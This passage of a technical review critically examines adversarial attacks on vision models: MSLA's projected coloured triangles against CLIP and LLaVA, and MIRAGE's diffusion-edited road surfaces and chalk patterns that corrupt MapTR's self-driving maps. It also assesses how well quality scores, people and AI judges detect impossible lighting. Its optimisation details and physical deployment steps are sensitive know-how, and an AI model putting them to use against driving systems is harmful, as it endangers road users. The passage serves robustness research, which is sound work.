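*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents MSLA, an attack that shines a coloured triangle onto the scene. MSLA doesn't use a diffusion model, but the paper tests it on the same 300 photographs as ITA, with the same labels and target models.

Nine numbers describe the triangle. Two set the centre of a circle, one sets its radius, three place the corners on the circle and three set the colour. The radius is at most a fifth of the image's shorter side, so the largest triangle covers about 5% of a square image.

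A genetic algorithm, another kind of evolutionary search, starts with 50 random triangles and mixes the numbers of the most harmful ones for up to 200 generations. It stops as soon as the model's top label is wrong. The search minimizes

log(probability of the correct label) − entropy

where entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its confidence over all the labels. The second term therefore rewards confusion in general.

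MSLA did far more harm than ITA in the digital test.

| Percentage correct | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| ITA, optimized | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| MSLA, optimized | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

The text models also did worse. LLaVA-1.6's answer score fell from 64% to 26%, and OpenFlamingo's fell from 45% to 3%. In one case, a model that had correctly counted three bears changed its answer to about 100.

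Zhao and colleagues report no results for random triangles, so it is unclear how much their search adds. They do show that the choice of score matters. When the search minimized only the probability of the correct label, EVA-CLIP's accuracy fell to 53% rather than 36%, so this version of the search missed some harmful triangles. ITA's search may have missed harmful lights in the same way, so EVA-CLIP's 84% does not guarantee that it is robust to three spots.

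The digital triangle also seems to behave more like translucent paint than light. Its transparency is fixed at 0.5, and if this means an equal mix of photograph and colour, a blue triangle on a white plate would halve the red and green in those pixels. A blue torch can add blue light to the plate but can't remove the red and green light already falling on it. A dark triangle would be even harder to project.

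### From the screen to the room

For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues put a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out in front of a torch. They started the search from the sheet's colour as the camera recorded it, so that the result would be closer to a colour they could produce. They then cut the triangle to the angles the search had found, projected it onto the chosen place and filmed each scene for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod.

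One model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. These examples show that a torch can trigger such errors, but Zhao and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary torch beam or a randomly placed triangle for comparison.

They also report physical results only as the share of video frames that each model misclassified in individual examples. Without an overall success rate for a stated number of objects, these results can't be compared directly with the digital test. Frames from a fixed camera filming a nearly still scene are not independent trials, so a 100% success rate over six seconds may be no stronger evidence than one successful photograph.

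The models ranked differently under digital and physical attacks, which suggests a large gap between the two. Digital attacks were most effective against OpenAI's CLIP, whose accuracy fell to 11%, and least effective against EVA-CLIP. In the physical tests, CLIP was among the models with lower attack success rates, and EVA-CLIP was among those with higher ones. If that reversal holds for more objects, a digital score doesn't indicate which model is safest under a real lamp.

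### Old targets and newer tests

The models in these experiments are old. OpenAI released the original CLIP in 2021, and BLIP-2 dates from 2023. The newest target in any of the three vision-language attacks is LLaVA-1.6, from January 2024, though Zhao and colleagues published their results in April 2026. The text models in their test and ITA's have at most 7 billion parameters. These results are therefore weak evidence about current commercial models, which have better image encoders and much more training.

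Reusing the same targets makes MSLA easy to compare with ITA, but adding newer ones would have taken little effort. All three groups used commercial OpenAI models to rate pictures, judge text or propose lights, but none reports trying its attack on those models.

More recent work targets machines that act on what they see. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* manipulates the overall indoor lighting around agents that follow written directions through a building. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) aim an optimized physical spotlight at scenes where a robot has to handle objects. They report that the robot's success rate on the baseline tasks fell to zero.

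## MIRAGE: searching a diffusion model for misleading road surfaces

MIRAGE, which Wang and colleagues described in a May 2026 preprint, attacks a model that maps the road for a self-driving car. It searches a diffusion model for changes to the road surface, such as shadows or wet patches, that hide a real road edge or create a false one.

### Drawing the map while driving

Self-driving systems often rely on high-definition maps, which mark lanes and road edges to within centimetres. People have to label much of each map by hand, and the maps soon go out of date, as Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*. Online map construction instead builds the map from the car's own sensor data during the drive. Lou and colleagues list Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto among the companies that use it.

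MIRAGE attacks the map model that Liao, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *MapTR*. The model takes pictures from six cameras around the car and outputs a top-down map of lines marking road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. Each line comes from a query, a slot in the network that proposes one list of points with a class and a confidence score. In MIRAGE's tests, a line counts as detected if its confidence is above 0.3.

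A planner then uses the map to choose a path. Wang and colleagues use A*, a standard algorithm for finding the path with the lowest total weight across a grid, with cells 25 cm wide. An open cell has a weight of 1, a cell with a lane divider 50, and a cell with a road boundary 200, so crossing a boundary adds as much weight as driving 50 metres on open road. If the boundary disappears from the map, the weight of those cells drops to 1 and the chosen path may run off the road. If a false boundary appears across the lane, the chosen path may swerve over the divider into oncoming traffic.

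### Redrawing six photographs at once

The generator is MagicDrive, a version of Stable Diffusion that Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind AdvHaze, adapted to produce street scenes as seen from six cameras. They trained it on 700 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Its inputs are a road layout seen from above, boxes around the vehicles and other objects, the camera positions and a text description.

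MIRAGE first encodes each photograph x into a latent code z₀. It adds an adjustable offset δ to the code, then mixes in noise:

noisy z = √a · (z₀ + δ) + √(1 − a) · noise

The strength setting is 0.3, which under Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule weights the image by about 0.77 and the noise by about 0.64. The model then runs the last six of its 20 denoising steps, guided by the true road layout, and decodes the result into a new picture. Wang and colleagues chose 0.3 because a higher strength moved vehicles and buildings, while a lower one didn't allow enough change to the road.

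MapTR draws a map from the six new pictures, and a loss scores how wrong it is. The gradient of the loss passes back through MapTR and the generator to δ, which changes by

δ ← δ − 0.05 · sign(gradient)

with every number in δ kept between −0.5 and 0.5. The search repeats this 30 times, which takes about eight minutes per scene on two graphics processors. It draws the noise only once, because fresh noise at every step would keep changing the picture that the search is trying to improve.

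At this resolution, the search can change all of the roughly 127,000 numbers in Stable Diffusion's latent codes for six views, compared with 21,000 in the snow attack on optical flow.

Wang and colleagues use two losses. To remove lines, the search minimizes

a · (average confidence of the queries) − b · (average spread of each query's points)

where a and b are weights. The first term pushes confidence down until lines drop below the threshold. The second scatters the points of the lines that remain, with more weight on the confident ones.

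To inject a false boundary, the search picks a target line across the road, for example six metres ahead, and selects the queries whose predicted points are already closest to it. It raises those queries' boundary confidence, moves their points towards the target line and suppresses competing lines.

### Steering with a sentence

These losses don't steer the search toward shadows or water. Wang and colleagues say that an unguided search can warp buildings or the sky in ways an attacker couldn't reproduce. They therefore add a CLIP direction loss, which compares the change in the picture with a phrase such as "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface".

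Let V be CLIP's image encoder and T its text encoder. The change in the picture is

d = V(new picture) − V(original picture)

and the loss is

1 − cos(d, T(phrase)) + 0.5 · max(0, cos(d, T(unwanted)))

The first part of the loss falls as the change points more towards the phrase. The second part penalises moving towards "distorted cars, warped buildings, unnatural sky". The search adds this loss, with a weight of 0.3 or 0.5, to the attack loss.

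The steering is probably weaker than it sounds. To isolate a concept such as "shadows", earlier methods that used a CLIP direction loss subtracted the text embedding of "a road" from that of "a road with shadows". MIRAGE uses the embedding of the whole phrase, which also covers the road already in the photograph. The direction loss is also traded off against an attack loss that doesn't reward shadows. Wang and colleagues don't report how closely the final changes matched the phrase, or how many of the pictures contained a visible shadow or wet patch.

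(They also tried to perturb the text prompt instead of the latent code, but this changed the whole scene rather than the road surface.)

The generator limits which conditions the search can find. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that MagicDrive's nights are too bright and that it can't produce weather missing from nuScenes.

### Results on 100 scenes for each goal

Wang and colleagues chose 100 scenes at random for each goal and compared MIRAGE with two other white-box attacks. One adds noise to the pixels, and the other is their own version of Lou and colleagues' attack, which places a printed patch at the roadside.

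The table below shows the average number of road boundaries that MapTR detected per scene when the attack aimed to remove them. A path counts as off-road if it crosses a boundary that MapTR detected in the original photographs. A false stop is a path that ends more than five metres short of its goal or moves more than 3.5 metres sideways from the original path.

| Removal attack | Boundaries detected | Drop | Off-road | False stop | "Unsafe plan" |
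|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.14 | | | | |
| Pixel noise | 2.28 | 72.0% | 55% | 34% | 95% |
| Patch | 6.58 | 19.2% | 39% | 20% | 95% |
| MIRAGE | 3.44 | 57.7% | 52% | 33% | 96% |

MIRAGE removed three times as many boundaries as the patch did, but fewer than the pixel noise. It affected the planner about as much as the noise did.

The off-road figures are a little uncertain because the appendix defines the measure differently, as a path that leaves the true road area. The paper gives no off-road rate for the original photographs under either definition.

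The "unsafe plan" rate is nearly useless for comparing the attacks because the two groups define it differently. Lou and colleagues counted a plan as unsafe if its path crossed the real edge of the road, and their patch raised the rate from 10% to 21%. Wang and colleagues instead count a plan as unsafe if the path's cost is even slightly higher than it was on the original map.

Their definition is also hard to reconcile with the removal attack, because deleting a line from a map can't raise the cost of the lowest-cost path. Either the attacks also moved or added lines, or Wang and colleagues measured the new path's cost on the original map, where almost any change of path would count as unsafe.

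The results for injection are in the next table.

| Injection attack | Boundaries detected | Change | Off-road | False stop | "Unsafe plan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.97 | | | | |
| Pixel noise | 7.15 | −1.82 | 11% | 25% | 92% |
| Patch | 8.91 | −0.06 | 3% | 5% | 87% |
| MIRAGE | 10.89 | +1.88 | 15% | 33% | 93% |

(The change for MIRAGE uses a slightly different starting count of 9.01, which appears in the text of the paper.)

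The patch hardly changed the map here, yet 87% of the plans made with it were "unsafe". The off-road and false-stop rates were only 3% and 5%, so those two measures are much more informative.

Wang and colleagues conclude that only MIRAGE can inject boundaries, but they counted boundaries across the whole map, not just at the target. Pixel noise may have created a line at the target while removing two or three others, since the injection loss also rewards suppressing competing lines. The planner made false stops in 25% of the scenes with pixel noise and 33% with MIRAGE. With 100 scenes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

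Some of the extra boundaries that MapTR detects in MIRAGE's images may also be real. On unedited nuScenes images, MapTR misses an average of 2.6 boundaries per image. MIRAGE redraws the road using the true layout as a guide, which could make a faint kerb clearer and help MapTR find it. Counting only new lines that match no true boundary would exclude these detections.

### What the pictures would have done without a search

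The paper and its appendices include neither a reconstruction baseline nor a random baseline. The row labelled "baseline" in the ablation tables is the full attack without the CLIP loss.

Wang and colleagues could have measured a reconstruction baseline with almost no extra work. The search starts with δ at zero, so its first pass already encodes the photographs, adds noise, redraws them and runs MapTR on the result. They would only have needed to record how many boundaries MapTR found in that pass.

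Gao and colleagues' tests suggest that redrawing could matter. The overlap between a network's predicted road area and the true area was 72.2% on real images and 61.1% on images that MagicDrive drew from pure noise. MIRAGE keeps much more of each photograph, so it should do less damage. But MapTR has to find thin lines, which are easier to spoil than a large area of road.

A random baseline would use offsets of the same size with random signs, and choose the worst of 30 to match the number of passes in the search. Lou and colleagues made a similar comparison on nuScenes images edited to simulate the glare of a torch at the roadside. The planned path crossed the true road edge in 10% of frames without the glare, 22% with the torch at the most effective of several random positions, and 27% with their own search. Random positions therefore accounted for 12 of the 17 extra percentage points.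 With a patch, random placement raised the rate by only one point and the search raised it by 11.

In mid-May the project page, WiSeR-Lab's *MIRAGE*, had no code, only a "Code Coming Soon" notice, although Wang and colleagues write that their code is available. With the code, outsiders should be able to run both baselines.

### Do shadows and wet roads cause the failures?

Wang and colleagues' ablations give little support for their explanation that plausible changes to the road, such as shadows and wet surfaces, caused the failures.

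Most of MIRAGE's effect appears without a text instruction to produce shadows or water. For injection, the search without text steering produced 1.88 extra boundaries, which is the headline result. Adding the shadow phrase raised this to 2.10, and adding the wet-road phrase raised it to 2.15. For removal, the search caused a drop of 57.7% both without steering and with the shadow phrase, and 53.8% with the wet-road phrase.

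The matching 57.7% is suspicious. If both runs covered the same 100 scenes, with one frame per scene, each must have removed exactly 470 of 814 boundaries. The comparison may come from a much smaller set of scenes. The reported compute also suggests this: the total is about 50 GPU hours, but at eight minutes per scene on two GPUs, the two main experiments alone would take about 53 GPU hours.

Wang and colleagues interpret the equal scores as evidence that steering makes the changes plausible without weakening the attack. For injection, they suggest that shadows provide straight edges that MapTR mistakes for boundaries. This explanation is reasonable, but its only support is the roughly 0.2 extra boundaries per scene.

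Another ablation varies the limit on δ, using only three scenes. Its percentages are consistent with totals of 22 boundaries for removal and 24 for injection, so a single boundary changes a result by more than four percentage points. A higher PSNR means two pictures are more alike. The PSNR column is for removal without steering.

| Limit on δ | PSNR | Removed | Removed, shadow phrase | Added | Added, shadow phrase |
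|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 40.8 dB | 45.5% | 45.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| 0.3 | 33.4 dB | 59.1% | 54.5% | 29.2% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 30.5 dB | 54.5% | 59.1% | 45.8% | 58.3% |
| 1.0 | 22.8 dB | 77.3% | 72.7% | 41.7% | 54.2% |

At the smallest limit, MapTR already loses 45.5% of the boundaries, although the PSNR is about 40 dB. PSNR is

10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

for pixel values from 0 to 1, so 40.8 dB is a typical difference of about 2.3 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. A shadow that darkened only 1% of the picture by 90 levels would cause a typical difference of nine levels. Whatever removed those boundaries, it was almost certainly not a visible shadow.

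Wang and colleagues don't specify which two pictures the PSNR compares, and the explanation depends on this. If they compared the attacked picture with the original photograph, the generator barely changed the photograph, and a very faint pattern was enough to make MapTR fail. That would make MIRAGE similar to an ordinary pixel attack at this setting.

They more likely compared it with the picture the generator produces when δ is zero, because Stable Diffusion usually loses more detail than 40 dB allows just by encoding and decoding a photograph. If so, the 2.3 levels measure only the change δ added, and redrawing the photographs may have removed many of the boundaries before the search changed anything.

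The removal results seem to fit this second explanation quite well. Without steering, raising the limit from 0.08 to 0.5 removed only about two more of the 22 boundaries. If the search caused nearly all the damage, the increase would probably be larger. Injection depends much more on the limit, rising from 12.5% to 45.8%, so the search probably contributes more to injection. But the three scenes are not typical, since the same setting added only 20.9% over 100 scenes.

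### Six views that need not agree

Even a visible shadow might be impossible in a real scene, because MIRAGE adjusts a separate offset for each camera and doesn't force the edits to agree across cameras. Wang and colleagues reply that the six views share the same road layout, and that MapTR's single map links them because the gradient from one error reaches every camera.

The shared layout helps keep the road in place, but it contains no shadows. The joint gradient encourages six edits that mislead MapTR together, but this doesn't ensure that they look like six views of one real road.

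MagicDrive normally reduces such mismatches by using features from the views to the left and right as it draws each view. It is unclear whether MIRAGE keeps this connection, because its published algorithm denoises the views one at a time. The algorithm also omits the boxes that MagicDrive uses to place vehicles. Wang and colleagues don't report any measurement of how well the edited views match, although the slight overlap between neighbouring cameras would allow a rough check.

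### Three ways to clean the input

Wang and colleagues argue that MIRAGE is especially dangerous because defences against pixel noise don't remove it. They tried JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. They also tried DiffPure, which adds some noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, a process meant to remove the attack as well.

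The table shows the boundaries detected per scene after each defence. The count on the original photographs was 8.14 for removal and 8.97 for injection.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Median filter | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, removal | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| Patch, removal | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 |
| MIRAGE, removal | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |
| MIRAGE, injection | 10.89 | 10.76 | 10.29 | 9.42 |

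The median filter restored 81% of the boundaries that pixel noise had removed, but only 36% of those that MIRAGE had removed.

Surviving these defences doesn't show that MIRAGE's changes are natural, because ordinary damage from the generator would survive them too. If the diffusion model blurred a kerb while redrawing the photograph, no filter could restore the lost detail. This damage wouldn't occur on the road, where camera images don't pass through a generator.

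DiffPure removed about three-quarters of the injected boundaries. Wang and colleagues suggest that it smooths away features that resemble boundaries but leaves the shadows and textures that hide real ones. But if the injected boundaries came from natural-looking shadows, DiffPure would be unlikely to remove them, because it relies on a model of natural images.

The paper's appendix mentions a test pipeline with six families of defences, but the results cover only these three. Wang and colleagues also suggest defences they haven't tried, such as comparing the map with lidar or checking whether shadows agree with the position of the sun. Applying the shadow check to MIRAGE's pictures would be a good test of whether they are physically plausible.

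### A second driving model

To test whether the attack transfers, Wang and colleagues took the same pictures, which they had made using only MapTR's gradients, and gave them to VAD, a driving model that plans a path directly from camera images. The table shows the average distance over three seconds between VAD's path on the attacked pictures and its path on the originals.

| Goal | Pixel noise | Patch | MIRAGE |
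|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.460 m | 0.464 m | 0.538 m |
| Injection | 0.435 m | 0.442 m | 0.454 m |

MIRAGE moved the path most for both goals, but the differences between attacks are small. The patch removed 19% of MapTR's boundaries and the pixel noise removed 72%, yet they moved VAD's path by almost the same distance. This suggests that VAD's path shifts by about 0.45 metres in response to many kinds of disturbance. If so, MIRAGE adds about eight centimetres for removal and almost nothing for injection. Running VAD on the reconstructed photographs would show whether redrawing alone accounts for those eight centimetres.

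Wang and colleagues say they also computed off-road and false-stop rates for VAD, but they don't report them. A half-metre shift might take a car over a lane marking or leave it inside its lane, depending on where it started and which way it moved.

### Two AI judges

To judge whether a driver could plausibly encounter each scene, Wang and colleagues used two fairly small open vision-language models, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, rather than human raters. The test used 200 images of each kind.

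| Images | Passed by InternVL3 | Passed by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Original nuScenes | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| MIRAGE | 79.9% | 84.4% |
| Pixel noise | 52.0% | 28.0% |
| Patch | 8.5% | 0.0% |

The pixel attack was bound to look bad because it could change each pixel by up to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25 levels on the 0–255 scale, or about three times the common limit of 8. A fairer test would lower the limit until the noise removed as many boundaries as MIRAGE, and then compare how the images look.

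The judges also disagreed about which images were unrealistic. Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was between 0.12 and 0.18, which is very low.

Wang and colleagues reply that kappa can be misleadingly low when both judges approve nearly everything, because there are few rejections for them to agree on. This is a fair point about the original photographs and, to a lesser extent, MIRAGE's images, but it is less convincing for pixel noise, where one judge passed about half of the images and the other about a quarter. They add that their claim rests only on the ranking, which was the same for both judges.

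Combining judges would probably help expose MIRAGE, although the paper claims it would not. The two judges passed 79.9% and 84.4% of MIRAGE's images, so they would agree on about 71% by chance if their verdicts were unrelated. Their kappa of 0.15 means that they actually agreed on about 75%. About 5% of the images were therefore rejected by both judges, and about 30% by at least one. For the original photographs, the share rejected by at least one judge was no more than 5%. A check that flagged any image rejected by either judge would therefore catch nearly a third of MIRAGE's images with few false alarms.

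The sample responses raise doubts about the judges. Gemma rejected an original photograph because the word "SLOW" on the road looked unnatural. InternVL3 gave full confidence to an image with pixel noise, with the explanation that it had no high-frequency perturbations. A judge that can overlook noise of up to 25 levels could also miss a faint adversarial pattern in MIRAGE's pictures.

The judges' instructions also referred to one image at a time, so the judges would probably have missed a shadow that stopped at the edge of one camera's view. They assessed realism without seeing the original photograph, so they couldn't check validity by comparing the road in the two images.

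### Chalk on a closed road

Wang and colleagues also tested MIRAGE on a closed road at their university. They mounted a 360-degree camera on the roof of a Tesla Model 3 and split its image into six views like those in nuScenes. They did not test the Tesla's own driving software.

The MIRAGE team recorded the empty road, ran MIRAGE on one frame and steered the search towards "patterns on the ground". Two team members copied the rough shape and position of the resulting patterns onto the asphalt in chalk. The car then drove over the road again, and MapTR produced a new map.

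In the removal test, the lane divider disappeared from the map, but both road boundaries remained. In the digital version, every line had disappeared. In the injection test, MapTR drew a false pedestrian crossing around the car and a fragment of a false boundary on the right, which Wang and colleagues describe as subtle.

This result shows that marks on a real road can make MapTR draw a wrong map. It provides little evidence about light or weather, because the search used neither of the two phrases from the main experiments and the team didn't use shadows or water. Chalk resembles road paint, so a map model might reasonably mistake pale marks across the asphalt for a crossing.

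It is also unclear whether the specific patterns mattered. Wang and colleagues didn't test random patterns drawn with the same amount of chalk, which could have had the same effect. They say both drives took place in the same lighting window, but later say that the time of day differed, so a change in daylight might explain part of the change in the map, especially as they report only one frame for each condition.

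In one road test, Lou and colleagues compared their method's torch placement with a random one. At a fork, MapTR drew the road correctly without a torch and slightly wrongly with the torch in a random place. With the torch where their method put it, MapTR drew a straight road and missed the fork. They also induced such errors at five sites.

Wang and colleagues call their test a proof of concept and don't claim it measures a success rate. They chose chalk because they could sweep it away within minutes, and they argue that a better-equipped attacker could copy the patterns more closely. They see the rough copy as evidence in MIRAGE's favour because the errors still went in the intended direction. They would need a control with random chalk patterns to support that argument.

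### Similar failures on unedited images

MapTR also fails on real photographs, which is the best reply to the concern about the generator. Wang and colleagues ran it on 6,008 unedited nuScenes samples, and it missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of them. They acknowledge that most of these errors are small, such as a line that ends too early, and would not affect a planner.

To find more serious errors, Wang and colleagues selected the 50 worst samples for each of three types of failure and ran the planner on them. The planned path left the road in 28% of the samples with both missing and false lines, and in 24% of those where missing lines dominated. They conclude that MIRAGE worsens failures MapTR already has, and that these failures are not artifacts of the generator.

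The first part is plausible, but the second doesn't follow. MapTR can miss a boundary in one image because a parked lorry hides it, and in another because the generator blurred the kerb, and the resulting maps would look alike. The comparison also makes the attack look stranger than Wang and colleagues suggest, because MIRAGE's 52% comes from randomly chosen scenes, while the 28% comes from some of the worst of thousands of real images.

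The researchers also drove for about 20 minutes in sunshine, shade and wet conditions, and found frames in which MapTR made errors near strong shadows or on unusual surfaces. They picked these frames by hand and don't report how often MapTR failed with and without shadows. The drive produced about 2,400 frames, at two a second, which is enough for a first estimate of those rates. If MapTR missed many more boundaries in shadow than on similar stretches without it, that would support the claim about shadows directly, without relying on generated images.

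Other evidence suggests that map models have trouble in bad weather. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) tested them on nuScenes with 16 fixed types of camera and lidar corruption, each at three levels of severity. According to Lou and colleagues, bad weather and sensor failures significantly lowered the models' performance. These conditions were also simulated, but nobody searched for the worst case, so the results can't depend on a pattern made for one model.

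Wang and colleagues tested only one generator and one map model, MapTR, and they list other map models as future work. MapTR draws each map from a single moment. *MapGCLR* (2026) describes newer models that also use earlier observations. MapTracker follows lines from one moment to the next, and HRMapNet stores information from earlier drives along the same road. Either model might keep a boundary on the map when a shadow hides it for a few frames. But a pattern painted on the road would appear in every frame, and eventually in the stored map as well.

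## Whether generated light and weather match the real thing

Most of the attacks so far come with some evidence that their pictures look real, such as an automatic quality score for relit faces, judgments from a panel of volunteers for TACTIC's weather, and judgments from two small AI models for MIRAGE's roads. A picture can do well on all of these checks and still have impossible shadows. Other researchers have studied how well such checks track real light.

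### What the quality scores compute

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of pictures, such as 5,000 generated foggy streets and 5,000 real ones. It runs every picture through Inception, a network that learned to name objects in photographs, and collects the network's internal features. For each set it then calculates the features' mean μ and their covariance Σ, which records how they vary separately and together. The score is

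FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

and lower is better. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real fog, and 5.5 and 1.5 in generated fog, the FID is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Nothing in the formula ties a generated picture to the scene it came from. A car that is too clear at 100 metres in one picture can largely balance out a car that is too faint at 20 metres in another.

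BRISQUE and NIQE score one picture at a time. Both begin by comparing each pixel with its neighbours:

(I − μ) / (σ + 1)

I is the pixel's brightness from 0 to 255, and μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of a small area around the pixel. In clean photographs the formula's results follow a typical bell-like curve, and noise, blur or compression changes the curve's shape. BRISQUE converts the shape into a score using a model trained on people's ratings of damaged photographs. NIQE measures how much the shape differs from that of a collection of clean photographs.

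That first step removes most of what a lighting attack changes. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have values of 80, 100 and 120. The brightest one has a normalized value of 20/17.3, or 1.15. A shadow that halves the light changes the pixels to 40, 50 and 60, and the normalized value becomes 1.09. Fog with a transmission of 0.5 and an airlight of 200 changes them to 140, 150 and 160, and the normalized value is again 1.09. Very thick fog would change the scores more because it flattens the texture, but the flattening affects the scores equally whether it is on a lorry 200 metres away or on the car's bonnet.

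LPIPS subtracts the network features of two images at each position and weights the squared differences so that the total matches human judgements of similarity. It measures how much an image has changed, not whether the change is correct, so a correct change from noon to dusk gets a worse score than a wrong shadow behind one bollard.

Comparing an edited image with a photograph of the correct result can still misjudge the edit. In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) used about 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs, one with a lamp off and one with it on, and asked editing models to switch the lamp. Under LPIPS and two pixel-based measures, PSNR and SSIM, a model that leaves the photograph unchanged sometimes scores best. One reason is that a model may light the room well but also shift the exposure or white balance, which counts as an error on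 every pixel.

*Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores like BRISQUE and NIQE mostly measure how good a picture looks rather than how physically accurate it is, and that they don't account for the typical flaws of diffusion models.

An image with physically impossible lighting can still score well on common image-quality metrics. For example, someone could take a photograph of a sunny street where everyone's shadow falls to the right, cut out one pedestrian with his shadow, flip the cut-out left to right and blend it back in. His shadow would then fall to the left, which a single sun could not produce. BRISQUE and NIQE would hardly change, because almost every small patch still comes from a real photograph. LPIPS would be small because most of the picture is untouched. If someone did this to thousands of photographs, FID would probably stay low too, since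 a network trained to classify objects should respond in much the same way to a pedestrian facing either direction.

### People rarely notice the wrong light

A person might not spot the flipped pedestrian. Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha tested how well people notice inconsistent lighting in *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes* (2001), a memo that became a journal article in 2005. They showed viewers groups of similar objects in which one was lit from a different direction, and photographs of real scenes with the lighting altered in places. Viewers were poor at quickly finding even large inconsistencies. The researchers suggest that people estimate the light on each object separately and don't check that the estimates agree.

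Human ratings of attack images are limited evidence that the lighting is physically accurate. When TACTIC's volunteers couldn't tell which of two pictures was more realistic, they had probably compared texture, colour and shape rather than the position of the sun. The people who rated AIR's relit faces had only two seconds per picture, and might have found more lighting errors with more time and a reason to look for them.

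Passers-by may not notice an odd shadow, which helps an attacker. A tester should therefore ask raters to mark the tip of each shadow and the top of the object that cast it. The tester can measure these marks, whereas asking whether an image "looks natural" gives only an impression.

### AI judges have a similar gap

Vision-language models are cheaper than volunteers, and papers on topics other than attacks also rely on them. *UniLumos* (2025) presents a relighting model and a benchmark, LumosBench, in which vision-language models judge whether the requested lighting appears in the output. Giroux and colleagues object that this scoring is imprecise because words are vague. "Light from the upper left" could describe either of two lamps 40 degrees apart.

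Küchler and colleagues tested vision-language models on their lamp pictures because these models had done well at judging whether lighting looks plausible overall, but found them unsuitable for checking light pixel by pixel. They also note that AI judges often miss local physical errors, although the judges' verdicts agree strongly with people's. Because people do this task badly, that agreement is weak evidence that the judges are accurate.

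An AI judge may therefore be good enough to decide whether a road looks wet. Its verdict is much weaker evidence that a shadow falls where the sun would cast it, and in MIRAGE the shadow's position is what could fool the map model.

### Checking shadows and fog by measurement

The geometry of shadows gives a stricter test. A line drawn from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it leads towards the light. If one lamp or the sun lights the scene, all such lines in the picture should meet at a single point, which can lie far outside the frame, or run parallel. Shadows may therefore fan out across a real photograph, so two shadows pointing in different directions don't prove that it's fake. The length of a shadow should also match the sun's elevation. A 1.5-metre post casts a 1.5-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a 4.1-metre one at 20 degrees.

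A tester can check fog in a similar way after generating it from a clear photograph. The earlier fog formula, solved for transmission, is

t = (I − A) / (J − A)

where I is the foggy pixel, J is the clear one and A is the colour of the fog. In even fog, −ln t grows in proportion to distance. A transmission of 0.55 at 20 metres gives 0.6, and 0.09 at 80 metres gives 2.4, which is four times as much at four times the distance. If a generated picture gives 0.6 at both distances, the model has laid a flat grey veil over the scene. The check needs a depth for each pixel, but many driving datasets include lidar.

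Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, measured the light in pictures from DALL·E 2, an early text-to-image model from OpenAI. He used pictures of garden spheres because a point's position within a sphere's outline determines its surface normal. Given the normals, each pixel's brightness is a weighted sum of nine spherical-harmonic coefficients, which ordinary least squares can recover. The face-relighting attack adjusts the same nine coefficients.

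Farid compared 50 generated pictures of a concrete sphere with 50 photographs. The median lighting coefficients of the two sets agreed fairly well, with an R² of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect fit). The main exception was light from in front of and behind the camera at once, which was common in the generated pictures but not in the photographs.

Farid then generated ten gardens with several spheres each and compared the light on five spheres in the same picture. R² was only 0.54 to 0.69, depending on the group of coefficients. So the typical light was about right, but it was often inconsistent between neighbouring spheres. Farid didn't measure groups of spheres in real photographs, where patchy shade or different materials would also lower the agreement, so the generator may not account for the whole gap.

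Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested the geometry of far more pictures. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from generated pictures by their pixels, then kept only the pictures it misclassified or classified with low confidence. This removed pictures with obvious flaws of texture or colour. They tested the remaining pictures with three other classifiers that did not receive the pixels. One used only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another used straight lines, and the third used an estimate of the perspective at each point.

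The best geometric classifiers reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.84 on pictures where the pixel classifier was at chance (about 0.5). In one generated street scene, the shadows under the pedestrians on the right point in a different direction from those on the left. In another picture, two chairs have shadows cast by different lights. The shadow classifier identified this second picture as generated, but the perspective classifier labeled it real.

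By a rough count from the supplement's breakdown of outdoor pictures made by Stable Diffusion XL, the shadow classifier flagged 59% and the perspective classifier flagged 85%. Without the matching false alarm rates on photographs, we can't tell from these figures how many pictures really had impossible shadows. A classifier can also learn differences that are physically possible, such as generated streets having fewer shadows or simpler outlines. Sarkar and colleagues support their interpretation with heat maps that highlight misdirected shadows, but these are selected examples.

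Both studies also concern images generated from text alone. An editing attack starts from a photograph with correct perspective and may keep most of that perspective. Its particular risk is that new shadows from the requested sun will appear beside old ones from the real sun.

### What newer generators achieve

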